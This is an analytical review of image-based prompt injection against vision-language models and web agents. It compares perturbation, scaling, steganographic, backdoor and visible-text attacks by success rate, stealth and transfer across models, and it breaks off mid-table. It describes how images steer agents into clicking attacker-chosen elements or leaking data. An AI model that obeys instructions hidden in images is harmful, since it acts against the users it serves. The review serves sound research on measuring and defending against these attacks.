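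Chen and colleagues, who propose a rival attack, tested CoTTA on harder goals. The model had to reveal private information or call a software tool with exact arguments while the user asked for something unrelated. On commercial models, neither CoTTA nor another method that writes instructions into the image succeeded more than 18% of the time. Two attacks that relied on surrogate gradients scored zero. One misspelled argument can make a tool call fail, so an answer that only resembles the target is often useless to the attacker.

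### Changing the apparent question

A perturbation might also make the model misread the user's request. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call their version CrossMPI in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*. A user could ask about the furniture in a photo, and the model could instead answer "What is the animal in the picture?" as if the photo showed a sheep.

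CrossMPI combines output optimization with a form of feature matching deeper in the model. It minimizes

L = L_out + αL_fuse + βL_freq.

The first term makes the attacker's answer more likely. The second compares the model's internal state with the state produced by the attacker's question and picture. It uses the middle layers, where the model combines image and text. The third discourages fine-grained noise, which is easier to see and tends to work only on the surrogate. The weights α and β balance the terms.

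With a budget of 16, the attack succeeded 66.36% of the time on average across six open models and three image collections. Success rates ranged from over 90% on several older models to between 12.75% and 29.41% on Qwen2.5-VL. For each target, the researchers also reported results from whichever surrogate worked best, which a real attacker might not be able to identify in advance. The attacker also knew the user's question when building the image.

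It is unclear how often the model misread the question and how often it detected a sheep in the image. The best competing method, which only matches the photo to a target picture, still scored 40.73% by the same measure. The choice of layers made little difference. In one comparison, the middle layers gave 90.16%, the early layers 89.20% and the final layers 87.25%.

### Steering web agents

On a web page, an attacker may control only one advertisement or product photo. Bailey and colleagues found that a square covering 7% of the image, whose pixels they could change freely, could make the model output their exact sentence 95% of the time if the square stayed in one place. If the square could appear anywhere, the attack failed even when the square covered 29% of the image.

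*MIRAGE*, a web-agent attack unrelated to the phone-app study of the same name, changes only a region of about 300 × 300 pixels in a fixed screenshot. It alters the region's content with an image generator and adds a perturbation to the darkest pixels. With white-box access to four open models, it made the agent choose the attacker's exact action and page element in 70.2% to 97.2% of cases. A separate test on LLaVA counted only the agent's stated next action, and success was 95.7% with both the generated content and the perturbation, and 73.6% with the perturbation alone. On models the images were not built for, success averaged only 10.5%.

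Real pages change between visits, so the output the attacker needs from the model can change too. Many agents number the items on a page and have the model answer with a number. If the attacker's product is item 21 on one visit and item 8 on the next, an image that always produces "21" will select the wrong product on the second visit. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* by optimizing each image across many rearranged versions of the page, with the correct number for each version as the target.

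An attack counted as successful only if the browser carried out the intended action. Across 2,250 tasks and six models, the average success rate was 91.9%, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier method under the same rule. The attacker could change only one image on the page but had full access to the agent's code and an open model while preparing that image. These results apply most directly to people who run open-source agents, because an attacker can download the same code and weights.

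## Whether published success rates can be ranked

No published study supports a ranking of all five methods by success rate. The nearest thing is a set of baselines in Pathade's steganography paper, which compares the author's combined hiding method with three other attacks:

| Attack | Reported success rate |
|---|---:|
| Combined steganography | 24.3% |
| Adversarial patch | 19.7% |
| Visible text overlay | 8.2% |
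| Plain bit-hiding | 6.3% |

An adversarial patch is an optimized perturbation that fills one visible area of the image, so the comparison covers every method except image scaling and backdoors. In this table, hidden instructions are three times as effective as visible ones. But Nagaraja and colleagues got GPT-4-turbo to follow conspicuous text 73% to 100% of the time, at least nine times the table's rate for visible instructions.

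### The gap for visible text

Pathade does not say which models were used for the text baseline, what instructions the text contained or how large the letters were. The cause of the gap is therefore unknown, but other results suggest how much each of these factors could contribute.

Differences in lettering could explain the whole gap in success rates. When Nagaraja and colleagues reduced the font scale to 0.20, the success rate fell to 10%, close to the 8.2% in the table.

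The choice of models could explain much of the difference in success rates. Five of Pathade's eight models were small open ones, and such models ignored the visible instruction in the tiger-photo test from *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*. If all five scored zero, an average of 8.2% across the eight would mean an average of about 22% on the three commercial models. Pathade also cites an earlier study by Kimura and colleagues in which visual prompt injection succeeded 15.8% of the time on GPT-4V. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which tested text injection on 12 models, found that success varied substantially between models and tasks, and that larger models were generally more vulnerable.

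Success rates also depend on the user's question. Nagaraja and colleagues sent no question that could compete with the payload, and Balakrishnan and colleagues helped the attacker even more by telling the models to follow the instructions in the image.

The payload probably matters less. GPT-4-turbo only had to output "XXX", whereas Pathade's prompts included attempts to extract information and bypass safety rules. But success with the hidden prompts ranged only from 18.7% for safety bypasses to 29.4% for information extraction, too narrow a range to explain a ninefold gap.

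Pathade counted an attack as successful if there was any clear evidence that the model had processed the prompt, while Nagaraja and colleagues required the attacker's intended output. The looser rule should have produced the higher success rate, but Pathade's reported rate was lower.

A separate doubt is whether the hidden messages caused the bit-hiding results. Plain bit-hiding scored 6.3%, but Pathade's enhanced version scored 18.9%, even though its secret key should make the payload harder to read. The enhanced version also changes up to three binary digits per color value in detailed areas. If disturbing the pixels altered the answers, those larger changes would explain the higher rate better than a hidden message could.

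### Four meanings of success

Studies use "success" to mean at least four different things: the model perceives the payload, its answer changes, it outputs the exact target, or an agent acts on the payload. The same attack can have very different success rates under each definition.

Zhao and colleagues tested their scaling images on web agents. Each agent worked on a page that contained harmless controls, elements belonging to the attacker and one altered image. The researchers recorded whether the agent reported the hidden instruction and whether it took a related harmful action.

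| Agent and outcome | Baseline | With SISS image |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini-3-Flash, perception | 37.33% | 67.67% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, harmful action | 2.33% | 4.00% |
| GPT-4o, perception | 12.67% | 30.33% |
| GPT-4o, harmful action | 1.67% | 3.67% |

With 300 cases per agent, Gemini-3-Flash's harmful actions rose from 7 to 12, a difference that could easily be chance. Perception of the instruction rose far more clearly. The ranking of the two agents also depends on the measure. Gemini-3-Flash perceived the instruction in 203 cases and GPT-4o in 91, but Gemini-3-Flash acted in 12 of those cases (6%) and GPT-4o in 11 (12%).

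A changed answer is also weak evidence that the payload got through. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) tested optimized perturbations with a budget of 16 on four small open models. It used seven target phrases, including a web address and a request for the user's card number, and compared 6,615 answers with those for the unaltered images.

| What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---:|
| The wording changed | 66.4% |
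| The answer changed substantially or completely | 46.6% |
| The answer contained anything related to the target | 0.756% |
| The answer contained the target or a close variant | 0.287% |
| The answer contained the target almost word for word | 0.030% |

The last row represents two answers. In one successful case, the user asked a model to extract the text from a screenshot of Python code, but the model described a web browser and gave the attacker's web address. In a partial success, a model given a shipping bill wrote about account numbers when the target phrase was a request for a card number.

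The size of this gap depends on the attack. Liu and Lao optimized an image for each phrase, then used an existing noise generator to transfer its effect to ordinary photographs. They suspect the generator lost most of the exact wording. *Image Hijacks* showed that a direct attack on a known model can do much better. The 66.4% is also an average of two extremes. Almost every answer changed on three of the models, while none of the 2,205 answers changed on BLIP-2.

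There is no reliable way to convert one kind of success rate into another. The web-agent study *MIRAGE* reimplemented an earlier perturbation attack, WebInject, and measured how often the agent stated the attacker's action and then how often it selected the right page element. The rates were 79.1% and 75.4% on LLaVA-1.6, and 81.6% and 17.2% on Phi-4. The two models were about equally vulnerable by the first measure, but by the second, the attack succeeded over four times as often on LLaVA-1.6.

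### How the judge changes the rate

Even when two studies aim to measure the same event, their judges may use different thresholds for success. CoTTA's 74% success rate on GPT-4o, for example, depends on the low similarity threshold of 0.3 that Ding and colleagues chose. The average score across all 100 images was 0.339.

With a success threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.3, the success rate would have been at most 23% instead of 74%. The scores add up to 33.9, and the 74 successes account for at least 74 × 0.3 = 22.2 of that, which leaves 11.7. Raising an answer's score from 0.3 to 0.8 uses another 0.5, so at most 23 answers could have reached 0.8.

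Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of a stricter judge when they tested their defense. Their main judge graded payload recovery on three levels and accepted partial recovery. It counted 43 of 70 undefended attacks (61.4%) as successful. A second judge, which required an exact match, counted only 11 of 70 (15.7%).

The estimated benefit of the defense varied less between judges. The researchers' detector reduced successful attacks by 60% under the main judge and by 64% under the stricter one, although the second figure is based on a drop from 11 successes to 4. Comparisons within one study may therefore depend less on the choice of judge than success rates do.

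Liu and Lao compared their judge's labels with those of Claude Opus 4.7 on 110 answers and found substantial agreement about whether the target had appeared. They call this calibration against a human labeler, but Claude supplied the labels. Agreement between two models does not show that either is right, because they can share the same mistakes. A sample of human labels would be a stronger check.

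### Comparisons under one protocol

No 2026 benchmark appears to run three or more of the five methods under one protocol. *BackdoorVLM* compares backdoors only with one another, and Liu and Lao leave text and steganographic attacks to future work.

Zhao and colleagues did not compare their scaling attack with visible text or older scaling attacks because visible text simply delivers an instruction, while older scaling attacks usually change what object or scene the model sees. Visible text would also fail their two-view test because the model can read it at full size. A test that never resized the image would instead be biased against scaling attacks, which need resizing to work.

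Two studies do compare text with optimized images on the same models, but they reach opposite results:

| Model and test | Best text result | Best optimized image |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-Next-72B, budget of 8 | 37.6% | 7.8% |
| LLaVA-Next-72B, budget of 16 | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| LLaVA-Next-72B, budget of 32 | 76.6% | 12.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6 web agent | 6.0% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.2 web agent | 8.6% | 70.2% |
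| Phi-4 web agent | 4.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL web agent | 27.0% | 95.6% |

The first three rows come from the pet-breed test in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*. Computing gradients on the 72-billion-parameter target took too many computing resources, so the attacker used a 7-billion-parameter surrogate with the same vision encoder. The highest success rates for perturbation also required the attacker to alter the image after preprocessing, which someone who only uploads a picture cannot do. Without that access, no perturbation attack succeeded more than 5.4% of the time. The unattacked model was wrong 9% of the time, so it would have chosen any particular wrong answer about 3% of the time by chance.

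The web-agent rows come from *MIRAGE* and show how often the agent chose the exact action and page element. The attacker had the target model's gradients and spent about an hour optimizing each image. The text attacks put a fixed instruction in the same part of the page, without tuning it to the model. Even without the generated content, the perturbation made the LLaVA-1.6 agent state the target action 73.6% of the time, versus 16.0% and 17.2% for the two text attacks.

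The studies tested attackers with different levels of access, so their results don't establish which method is better in general. Text beat perturbations when the attacker had to rely on a surrogate model, while optimized images beat untuned text when the attacker had the target's weights.

### An experiment that could settle a ranking

A fair experiment would compare attackers with the same access. One group would control only an image, another could also query the target model, a third would have the model's weights, and a fourth could influence its training. Backdoors belong in the fourth group, and researchers would need to report the chance of planting the backdoor separately from the trigger's success rate.

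Within each group, every method would use the same photographs, payloads, target models and user questions, including some questions unrelated to the payload. The researchers would test each image at full size and after a realistic reduction, and report the results separately so that the choice of image size did not determine the ranking.

Researchers would also have to match the attacks for stealth. They could adjust each attack until the same share of viewers noticed it, rather than relying on PSNR, and then compare success rates. They would tune each method on a separate set of images, with the same computing time and number of queries, and fix its settings before the final test.

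Controls would show how much of the success came from the payload:

net effect = P(success | attack) − P(success | control).

The control for text could be an unrelated sentence in the same lettering. For steganography, it could be the same number of scrambled bits, and for perturbations and scaling, an image made to deliver a different payload. For backdoors, researchers would show the trigger to a copy of the model trained on clean data.

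Every answer would then receive separate scores for perception, change, exact output and action. A program could check exact wording and completed actions. People could label a sample of answers for perception and change without knowing which method had produced each one.

Finally, the test would have to be large enough. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, each method needs about

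n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent attempts. Distinguishing 25% from 20% takes about 1,100 attempts per method, and repeated queries with the same image do not count as independent. With 100 images per method, the number in CoTTA's main tests, an experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 20 percentage points between rates near 50%.

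## Whether people notice the manipulation

A fair ranking would compare attacks that viewers notice equally often, but many studies don't test whether viewers notice the changes. They instead report PSNR, which is calculated from the average squared change in pixel values (MSE). If a steganography program replaces the last binary digit of every color value with a random bit, about half the values change by 1, so the MSE is 0.5. Changing every value by 16, a common perturbation budget, gives an MSE of 256.

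The scaling paper *Chameleon* reports a normalized distance d, which is the root-mean-square change divided by 255. PSNR is then −20 · log₁₀ d, so the paper's mean distances of 0.0693 and 0.0847 also convert to decibels:

| Change to the image | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random last digits | 0.5 | 51.1 dB |
| 16 levels at every value | 256 | 24.0 dB |
| *Chameleon*, genetic algorithm | 312 | 23.2 dB |
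| *Chameleon*, hill climbing | 466 | 21.4 dB |

### Chameleon's claim of invisibility

Zeeshan and Satti call *Chameleon*'s changes imperceptible and say that the distances are well below perceptual thresholds, but they do not name a threshold or report a test with people. By their distance measure, their average image is more distorted than one in which every pixel value changes by 16. Pathade describes adversarial patches as highly visible and gives them a PSNR of 22.1 decibels, which lies between *Chameleon*'s two averages.

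The worst images are much more distorted. The largest distances for the two search methods, 0.1956 and 0.2197, correspond to 14.2 and 13.2 decibels. Quiring and colleagues counted a scaling attack below 15 decibels as a failure.

The comparison with patches is somewhat unfair to *Chameleon*, because a patch concentrates its changes in one place while *Chameleon* spreads noise over a large picture. Some of its originals were 4,368 × 4,368 pixels. If such a picture is shown at a third of its width and the software averages each 3 × 3 block, independent noise shrinks to a third of its strength. The average for the genetic algorithm would then rise to about 33 decibels. The noise could be hard to see at that size and obvious when the user zooms in, but without a viewing test, the claim that it is imperceptible has little support.

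### Why equal PSNR does not mean equal visibility

PSNR depends on the size of the changes, not on where they are. Random noise that moves every value in a photo of gravel up or down by 4 gives 36 decibels, but is hard to see because gravel already varies from pixel to pixel. Letters 10 levels darker than a plain wall, covering 1% of the picture, give 48 decibels, which is a better score, but a viewer could well read them.

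The backdoor study *Poison Ink* reports the same problem with real viewers. Zhang and colleagues showed 30 volunteers, all familiar with backdoor attacks, an original image beside a copy containing a trigger and asked which was the original. Guessing would give the right answer half the time. The volunteers were right every time for four visible triggers, including a pasted patch. For triggers hidden in the last binary digits, they were right 48% of the time on photographs from the ImageNet collection and 57% on the tiny images of CIFAR-10. Those triggers had a measured PSNR of 51.1 decibels, as in the calculation above.

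A faint checkerboard-like trigger had a PSNR of about 39 decibels on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but the volunteers picked the original 62% of the time on ImageNet and 83% on CIFAR-10. Pathade's steganographic images had almost the same PSNR, 38.4 decibels, and people identified them only 54.2% of the time. The participants and pictures differed, but a single PSNR threshold cannot establish that an attack is invisible.

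The near-50% results in *Poison Ink* may also be less precise than they look. The study reports 1,500 answers for each method, but every nonzero error rate is a multiple of 1/60, which would be very unlikely with that many answers. If each rate came from 60 answers, the near-50% results would have margins of error of about 13 percentage points.

For scaling attacks, PSNR is measured on the full-size image, but users often see a thumbnail or a version fitted to the screen. Older attacks target a particular resizing method, so the hidden picture may not appear in a preview made with a different one. The letters in a SISS image emerge through ordinary averaging, so a thumbnail might reveal them to a person as well as to a model. SISS generates a new scene instead of altering an existing photo, so PSNR cannot be calculated for it. Zhao and colleagues make no claim about human perception, but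 they try to keep the text out of smooth areas, where it is more exposed.

Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, call three kinds of faint text nearly imperceptible but report no human test. Two differ from a plain black or white background by only 5 levels, which makes the description plausible. The third is text at 25% opacity. White letters at that opacity would brighten a mid-gray area by about 32 levels, enough for many viewers to notice. Nagaraja and colleagues also report no human test of their blended text.

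### How the task changes the result

Pathade's paired test is the largest of these studies, with 150 participants and a chance level of 50%. The result, 54.2%, is below the 60% threshold that Pathade sets for adequate hiding, but the study's inconsistencies make it unreliable. Pathade also cites the participants' low agreement, a kappa score of 0.23, as support for invisibility. But kappa is about zero when people answer at random, so 0.23 suggests that participants were responding to some of the same cues, even if those cues often misled them.

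Showing one image at a time is closer to normal use. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested people on M-Attack-V2, a perturbation attack that makes a model describe a different picture. Participants labeled 50 images, half of them altered, as perturbed or clean. The researchers averaged the results over ten groups:

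| Perturbation budget | Altered images flagged | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| 16 | 42% | 2% |

At a budget of 16, most altered images passed even though participants were looking for changes. However, people who flag only obvious cases can miss many images that they would identify if they had to choose. A standard way to separate caution from ability is to calculate sensitivity,

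d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of altered images flagged, F is the share of clean images flagged, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The budget of 16 gives d′ = −0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85. Under the usual model, someone with this sensitivity would pick the altered image from a pair about 90% of the time. The figure for a budget of 8 is about 73%. Both are estimates from group averages, but they suggest that these perturbations are much easier to see than the 42% and 27.4% imply.

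A second experiment compared four perturbation attacks, all with a budget of 16. Ten participants each saw 40 images and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. They chose 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 32% from M-Attack-V2 and 30% from its predecessor, M-Attack. AnyAttack's images looked most perturbed even though their average pixel distance was slightly smaller than SSA-CWA's. The experiment ranks the attacks but does not measure how often people would notice them, because every image was altered and participants had to select exactly half, which fixed the average at 50%.

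Allowing people to answer that nothing is wrong can also produce very low detection rates. In *Invisible Adversarial Patch* (*IAP*, 2025), 28 people with a machine-learning background compared clean images with copies containing an optimized patch. They could say that the left image was altered, the right one, both or neither. They identified an ordinary patch 94.5% of the time and the study's less visible patch 4.2%. Random answers would have been right 25% of the time, so the 4.2% mainly reflects how often people judged both images clean. Still, the contrast shows that some patches are less conspicuous than those Pathade describes.

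### MIRAGE's comparison of web attacks

The web-agent study *MIRAGE* asked 30 people which of two screenshots looked malicious. One always contained a *MIRAGE* image and the other a competing attack. Each person saw two pairs for each competitor, which gave 60 votes per comparison. The study also reports LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference on which lower scores mean a closer match to the original:

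| Competing attack | Its LPIPS (× 100) | Votes against it | Votes against *MIRAGE* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain instruction | not reported | 54 | 6 |
| Instruction to ignore the context | not reported | 59 | 1 |
| Pop-up | 9.3 | 52 | 8 |
| Inserted page text (EIA) | 20.9 | 58 | 2 |
| Full-screen perturbation (WebInject) | 27.5 | 55 | 5 |

*MIRAGE* had the best LPIPS score, 6.8, and clearly looked less suspicious than its competitors. According to the paper's text, people flagged it only 8 times in all, but the votes in the table add up to 22 out of 300, which is also low.

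The comparison does not show that people would overlook *MIRAGE* on an ordinary web page. No pair contained a clean screenshot, and four of the five competitors used visible text. A participant could pick the screenshot with the strange instruction without examining the other one.

The researchers found that limiting the pixel perturbation to dark areas improved the LPIPS score from 10.6 to 6.8 and reduced attack success by less than two points. They acknowledge that the altered region can be noticeable on a simple, light background. A merchant attacking through a product photo could choose a dark, detailed picture, but an attacker who has to use a particular white banner might not be able to hide the changes.

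### Visible triggers that look ordinary

The volunteers in *Poison Ink* always spotted a pasted patch because they could compare the image with the original. The trigger in *BadNets* is a sticky note on a stop sign. A driver who passes the sign has no clean copy to compare it with, so they may see the note without suspecting anything.

For an invisible trigger, the test is whether people can tell the altered image from the original. Last-digit hiding and *Poison Ink*'s own trigger come close to passing. An attacker can easily put a visible trigger, such as a sticker, on a real object, but changing a pixel value by one level is practical only in a digital file.

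People can also notice readable text without suspecting its purpose. Passersby can read a poster without realizing that its message is meant for a robot, but the purpose is easier to guess if the wording addresses an AI assistant by name. None of these paired comparisons measures whether people become suspicious in this way.

### When nobody inspects the image

Stealth helps the attacker only if someone looks. If an attack works with probability s, a person inspects the image with probability v, and that person notices the attack with probability h, the chance of succeeding unnoticed is

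s × (1 − v × h),

assuming that these events are independent. Suppose visible text works 90% of the time and every inspector notices it, while a perturbation works 60% of the time and 42% of inspectors notice it. If people inspect one image in ten, the text succeeds unnoticed 81% of the time and the perturbation 57%. The perturbation becomes the better choice only when people inspect more than about 46% of the images.

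When an agent takes hundreds of screenshots while its user does something else, v is close to zero, so an attacker can use large, plain letters without losing stealth. But human visitors see advertisements too, and the website's staff may review them before publication. Someone who uploads a single photo to a chatbot has probably looked at it, though perhaps only as a thumbnail. Being noticed also does more harm to attackers who plan to reuse an image, since one complaint can lead a platform to remove every copy.

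A user can also stop an attack without noticing anything in the image. *MIRAGE* recommends that users explicitly approve an agent's critical actions. A user who is asked to approve buying the wrong product can refuse, even if the perturbation is invisible.

### A test that could settle the question

A convincing study would test all five methods on the same kinds of pictures, at the sizes people see on phones and computers, using only attack images that work on a model. To measure suspicion in normal use, it would have one group of participants check pictures before giving them to an assistant, then say whether anything had seemed odd. This group would not know that the study was about attacks. A second group would know about the manipulation and try to identify the altered image in each pair, which would show whether the change was visible at all.

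Existing human studies supply many of the safeguards. *SCOOTER* (2025) mixes real and modified images, assigns them at random and includes six attention checks among the 106 images each person rates. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) screens participants for color vision and calls for at least 600 people for each combination of attack and target model. The survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) shows each picture clean and at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8, which can reveal the budget at which people begin to notice. Showing each version to different people would be better, because someone who sees the same photo five times can compare the versions from memory.

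The researchers would also need to decide in advance what detection rate still counts as invisible. They might require the whole 95% confidence interval for the paired test to lie below 55%. A result not significantly different from guessing would not be enough, because a small study can miss a real difference. About 2,400 independent judgments per method would give a margin of error of two percentage points, and repeated answers from one person would count for less than the same number from different people.

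## Whether an attack carries over to other models

An attacker who posts an image online may not know which model will process it, so the attack may have to work on untested models. It may also have to work with questions the attacker didn't anticipate, on pictures other than the one used to develop it, and after preprocessing that differs between services. Papers use "transfer" for several of these, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

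If the attacker controls only the image, every method has to work across user questions. The other requirements differ:

| Method | Other models | Other carrier images | Other preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scaling | The model must read and obey the revealed text | Not needed, since the attacker can recalculate | The service must shrink the image in a suitable way |
| Steganography | The model would need a decoder | Not needed | The hidden data must survive |
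| Backdoors | Only models that inherit the backdoor respond | The trigger must work on many pictures | The trigger must survive |
| Readable text | The model must read and obey it | Not needed | The letters must stay legible |
| Perturbations | Needed unless the attacker has the target's weights | Not needed if the attacker recomputes | The pattern must survive |

### Readable text and the shared ability to read

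Attacks that write text in an image rely on the ability to read, which developers deliberately give every vision-language model. In the font-size tests by Balakrishnan and colleagues, all four models began to follow printed requests far more often at similar letter sizes. The researchers also used JinaCLIP, a separate model that encodes both pictures and text, to measure the distance between each picture's encoding and that of the typed request. Success rates tended to be higher when this distance was smaller, with correlations of −0.71 to −0.80 across the 12 font sizes for the four models. Text that one model can read is therefore likely to be legible to others.

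The models differed far more in how often they complied:

| Model | Best success as an image | Success as typed text |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.6% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.2% | 48.9% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 75.5% | 85.0% |

The most effective type of request also varied by model. With 20-pixel letters, GPT-4o complied with 38.4% of requests written by TAP, a program in which a language model keeps rewriting a request until it works. No other type exceeded 5% on that model. Qwen3-VL was most vulnerable to GCG, which adds strings found by gradient search and succeeded 72.9% of the time on Qwen3-VL but 4.9% on GPT-4o. TAP would be the more reliable choice against an unknown model, since it was the best type, or within two percentage points of the best, on three of the four models.

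### Scaling and shared resampling code

The older pixel-by-pixel scaling attack depends on the resizing software. Two unrelated models receive the same hidden picture if their services use the same library, resampling method and output size. The same model can receive the hidden picture through one application and the harmless picture through another.

Once the text appears, the attack also depends on the model's ability to read it. For SISS, Zhao and colleagues selected training images with the open model Qwen2.5-VL and then tested four closed models:

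| Target | Success at 64 × 64 | Success at 128 × 128 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.67% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.33% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.67% | 30.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 54.33% | 7.0% |

The attack carried over well at 64 pixels, where Qwen3.5-Plus, from the same family as the surrogate, was only two points more vulnerable than GPT-4o. At 128 pixels, it succeeded more than four times as often on Claude as on Gemini. A low success rate in the two-view test can also mean that the model had already read the message at full size.

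The researchers shrank the images before sending them to the models, so every model received the same small copies. The results therefore show that different models can read the revealed text, but not whether the services' own resizing would reveal it.

### Steganography without a shared decoder

Pathade reports that steganographic attacks developed on one model succeeded on others 8.7% to 16.4% of the time. Attacks trained on LLaVA had a success rate of 21.3% on other models with CLIP-based encoders, above that range, and 9.8% on models with a Q-Former, a different kind of connecting layer. Attacks developed on open models succeeded on commercial ones 12.1% of the time on average. The rates Pathade gives for the three commercial models in the main test average 16.4%.

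The range is weak evidence that hidden instructions carry over to other models, because it is unclear what transferred. Of the three hiding methods, only learned hiding uses a target model to build the image, so bit-level and frequency hiding have no surrogate to transfer from. Pathade does not report the cross-model results for learned hiding separately, so the higher rate on models with similar encoders could come from perturbations rather than hidden instructions.

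### Backdoors and inheritance

A trigger has little effect on a model that never learned it, as Lin and colleagues confirmed with an unpoisoned model. A backdoor therefore carries over to another model only if that model is trained on the poisoned data or built from the poisoned weights, so poisoning LLaVA gives an attacker no control over Claude or Gemini.

A poisoned dataset can plant the same backdoor in models with different designs if enough poisoned samples remain after cleaning. Anyone who copies or fine-tunes a model with poisoned weights also gets the backdoor. A poisoned vision encoder, as in BadVision, can carry the backdoor into systems that use different language models.

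A model built on a poisoned one may not inherit the backdoor, since further training on clean data can weaken it. The vision-language studies did not track a poisoned model's use in other developers' products, so they can't show how many models built on it would keep the backdoor.

### The dispute over perturbations

Studies of optimized perturbations appear to contradict one another about transfer. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried to build images that would make models comply with harmful requests. They worked with more than 40 open models and minimized

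L(image) = −Σₙ Σₘ log pₘ(answerₙ | requestₙ, image),

where pₘ is the probability that model m gives the harmful answer to request n. The resulting image makes every attacked model more likely to comply with every request in the set.

The images always worked on the models used to build them but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. Images optimized on eight models at once worked on all eight, including for new requests, but on no models outside the group.

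The exceptions were closely related models. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were, and an image scored about 87.5% on the model used to build it. On three models with the same starting weights but additional training data, the image raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Building an image against eight models closely related to the target at once brought the score near its maximum on most targets.

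Even this approach failed on a version of the model trained in two stages, first the connecting layer alone, then that layer and the language model together. Neither stage retrains the vision encoder, so both versions probably encoded the image identically. The attack must have depended on how the later layers used that encoding.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, reported much better transfer with M-Attack. At each step, the program takes a random crop covering at least half of the altered image, enlarges it, and moves its encoding toward that of a target picture, using three CLIP encoders together. On 100 images, with a budget of 16, the attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Matching whole images gave the closest match on the surrogate encoders but the lowest success on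 the target models, which suggests that the attack had become too specialized to the surrogates.

*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) introduced FOA-Attack, which also matches groups of patches. Its test used 1,000 images and required a similarity score above 0.5, instead of 0.3, for an attack to count as successful. FOA-Attack succeeded 75.1% of the time on GPT-4o, 53.4% on Gemini 2.0 and 11.9% on Claude 3.5. In the same test, M-Attack's rates were 60.3%, 44.8% and 6.0%.

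Different goals explain much of the gap between these results and the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues found. M-Attack and FOA-Attack are designed to make a model describe a different picture. The model already describes what it sees, so the attacker only has to change what it appears to see. Vision encoders trained on different data still learn to distinguish a cake from a car, which gives the attacker shared features to exploit. A jailbreak has to make the model comply with many harmful requests, and there is no ordinary picture of compliance for the attacker to imitate.

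The attacks also used different surrogate models. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized their images against complete vision-language models, so the images could depend on quirks of a particular connecting layer or language model. M-Attack and FOA-Attack used only image encoders, and M-Attack also used random crops so that it didn't depend on one exact view of the picture.

Loose scoring raised M-Attack's reported success rates. Li and colleagues labeled each target picture with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o's description matched at least one keyword in 82% of cases, but all of them in only 13%. The rates were 75% and 11% for Gemini, and 31% and 3% for Claude. M-Attack and FOA-Attack were tested by asking for a description, so the results provide little evidence about how the attacks perform on other user questions.

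Transfer seems to become harder as the required output becomes more specific, although no experiment has varied the goal while keeping everything else the same. The closest evidence comes from Ding and colleagues, who gave M-Attack and FOA-Attack a picture of a written sentence as the target. When they compared GPT-4o's answers with the sentence itself, M-Attack succeeded only 32% of the time and FOA-Attack 42%. The failure of surrogate-gradient attacks in stricter tests by Chen and colleagues is consistent with this pattern.

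The two sides are compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that transfer attacks are impossible, and the later attacks succeeded at an easier task.

### CoTTA's results by target

CoTTA, the attack that combines a perturbation with faint text, tries to transfer a particular sentence. Ding and colleagues compared it with FOA-Attack under what they call the hard criterion, which is meant to require the exact target sentence:

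| Target | FOA-Attack, 100 images | CoTTA, 100 images | FOA-Attack, 1,000 images | CoTTA, 1,000 images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 74% | 41.3% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 53% | 22.8% | 54.4% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 69% | 81% | 58.4% | 73.2% |
| Claude-4.5 | 3% | 7% | not tested | not tested |

The larger test confirms CoTTA's advantage on three of the models. On Claude, the difference between 3 and 7 successes in 100 could easily be chance.

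The threshold for success was low, as it was on GPT-4o, so these results show that the sentence's general meaning often transferred, but not that its exact wording did. In the 100-image test, at most 18 answers from GPT-5 and 21 from Gemini could have reached a similarity of 0.8.

CoTTA's closer control of the short answer "None of the above" carried over to GPT-5, with a 58% success rate and an average similarity of 0.576, and to Gemini, with a 79% success rate and an average similarity of 0.787. FOA-Attack succeeded 12% of the time on GPT-5 and 42% on Gemini. On Claude, CoTTA succeeded twice in 100 attempts.

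Claude's resistance might come from a vision encoder that differs from the three CLIP surrogates, or from some other part of the system. Later results suggest that newer Claude models are not resistant to perturbations in general.

### Resistance of current models

In August 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues tested their attack IAU-FOA on five recent commercial models. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used five surrogates, including three CLIP encoders, and a budget of 16. The model had to describe the altered image in no more than 25 words, and a similarity of at least 0.5 to its description of the target picture counted as success:

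| Target | Better of two earlier attacks | IAU-FOA |
|---|---:|---:|
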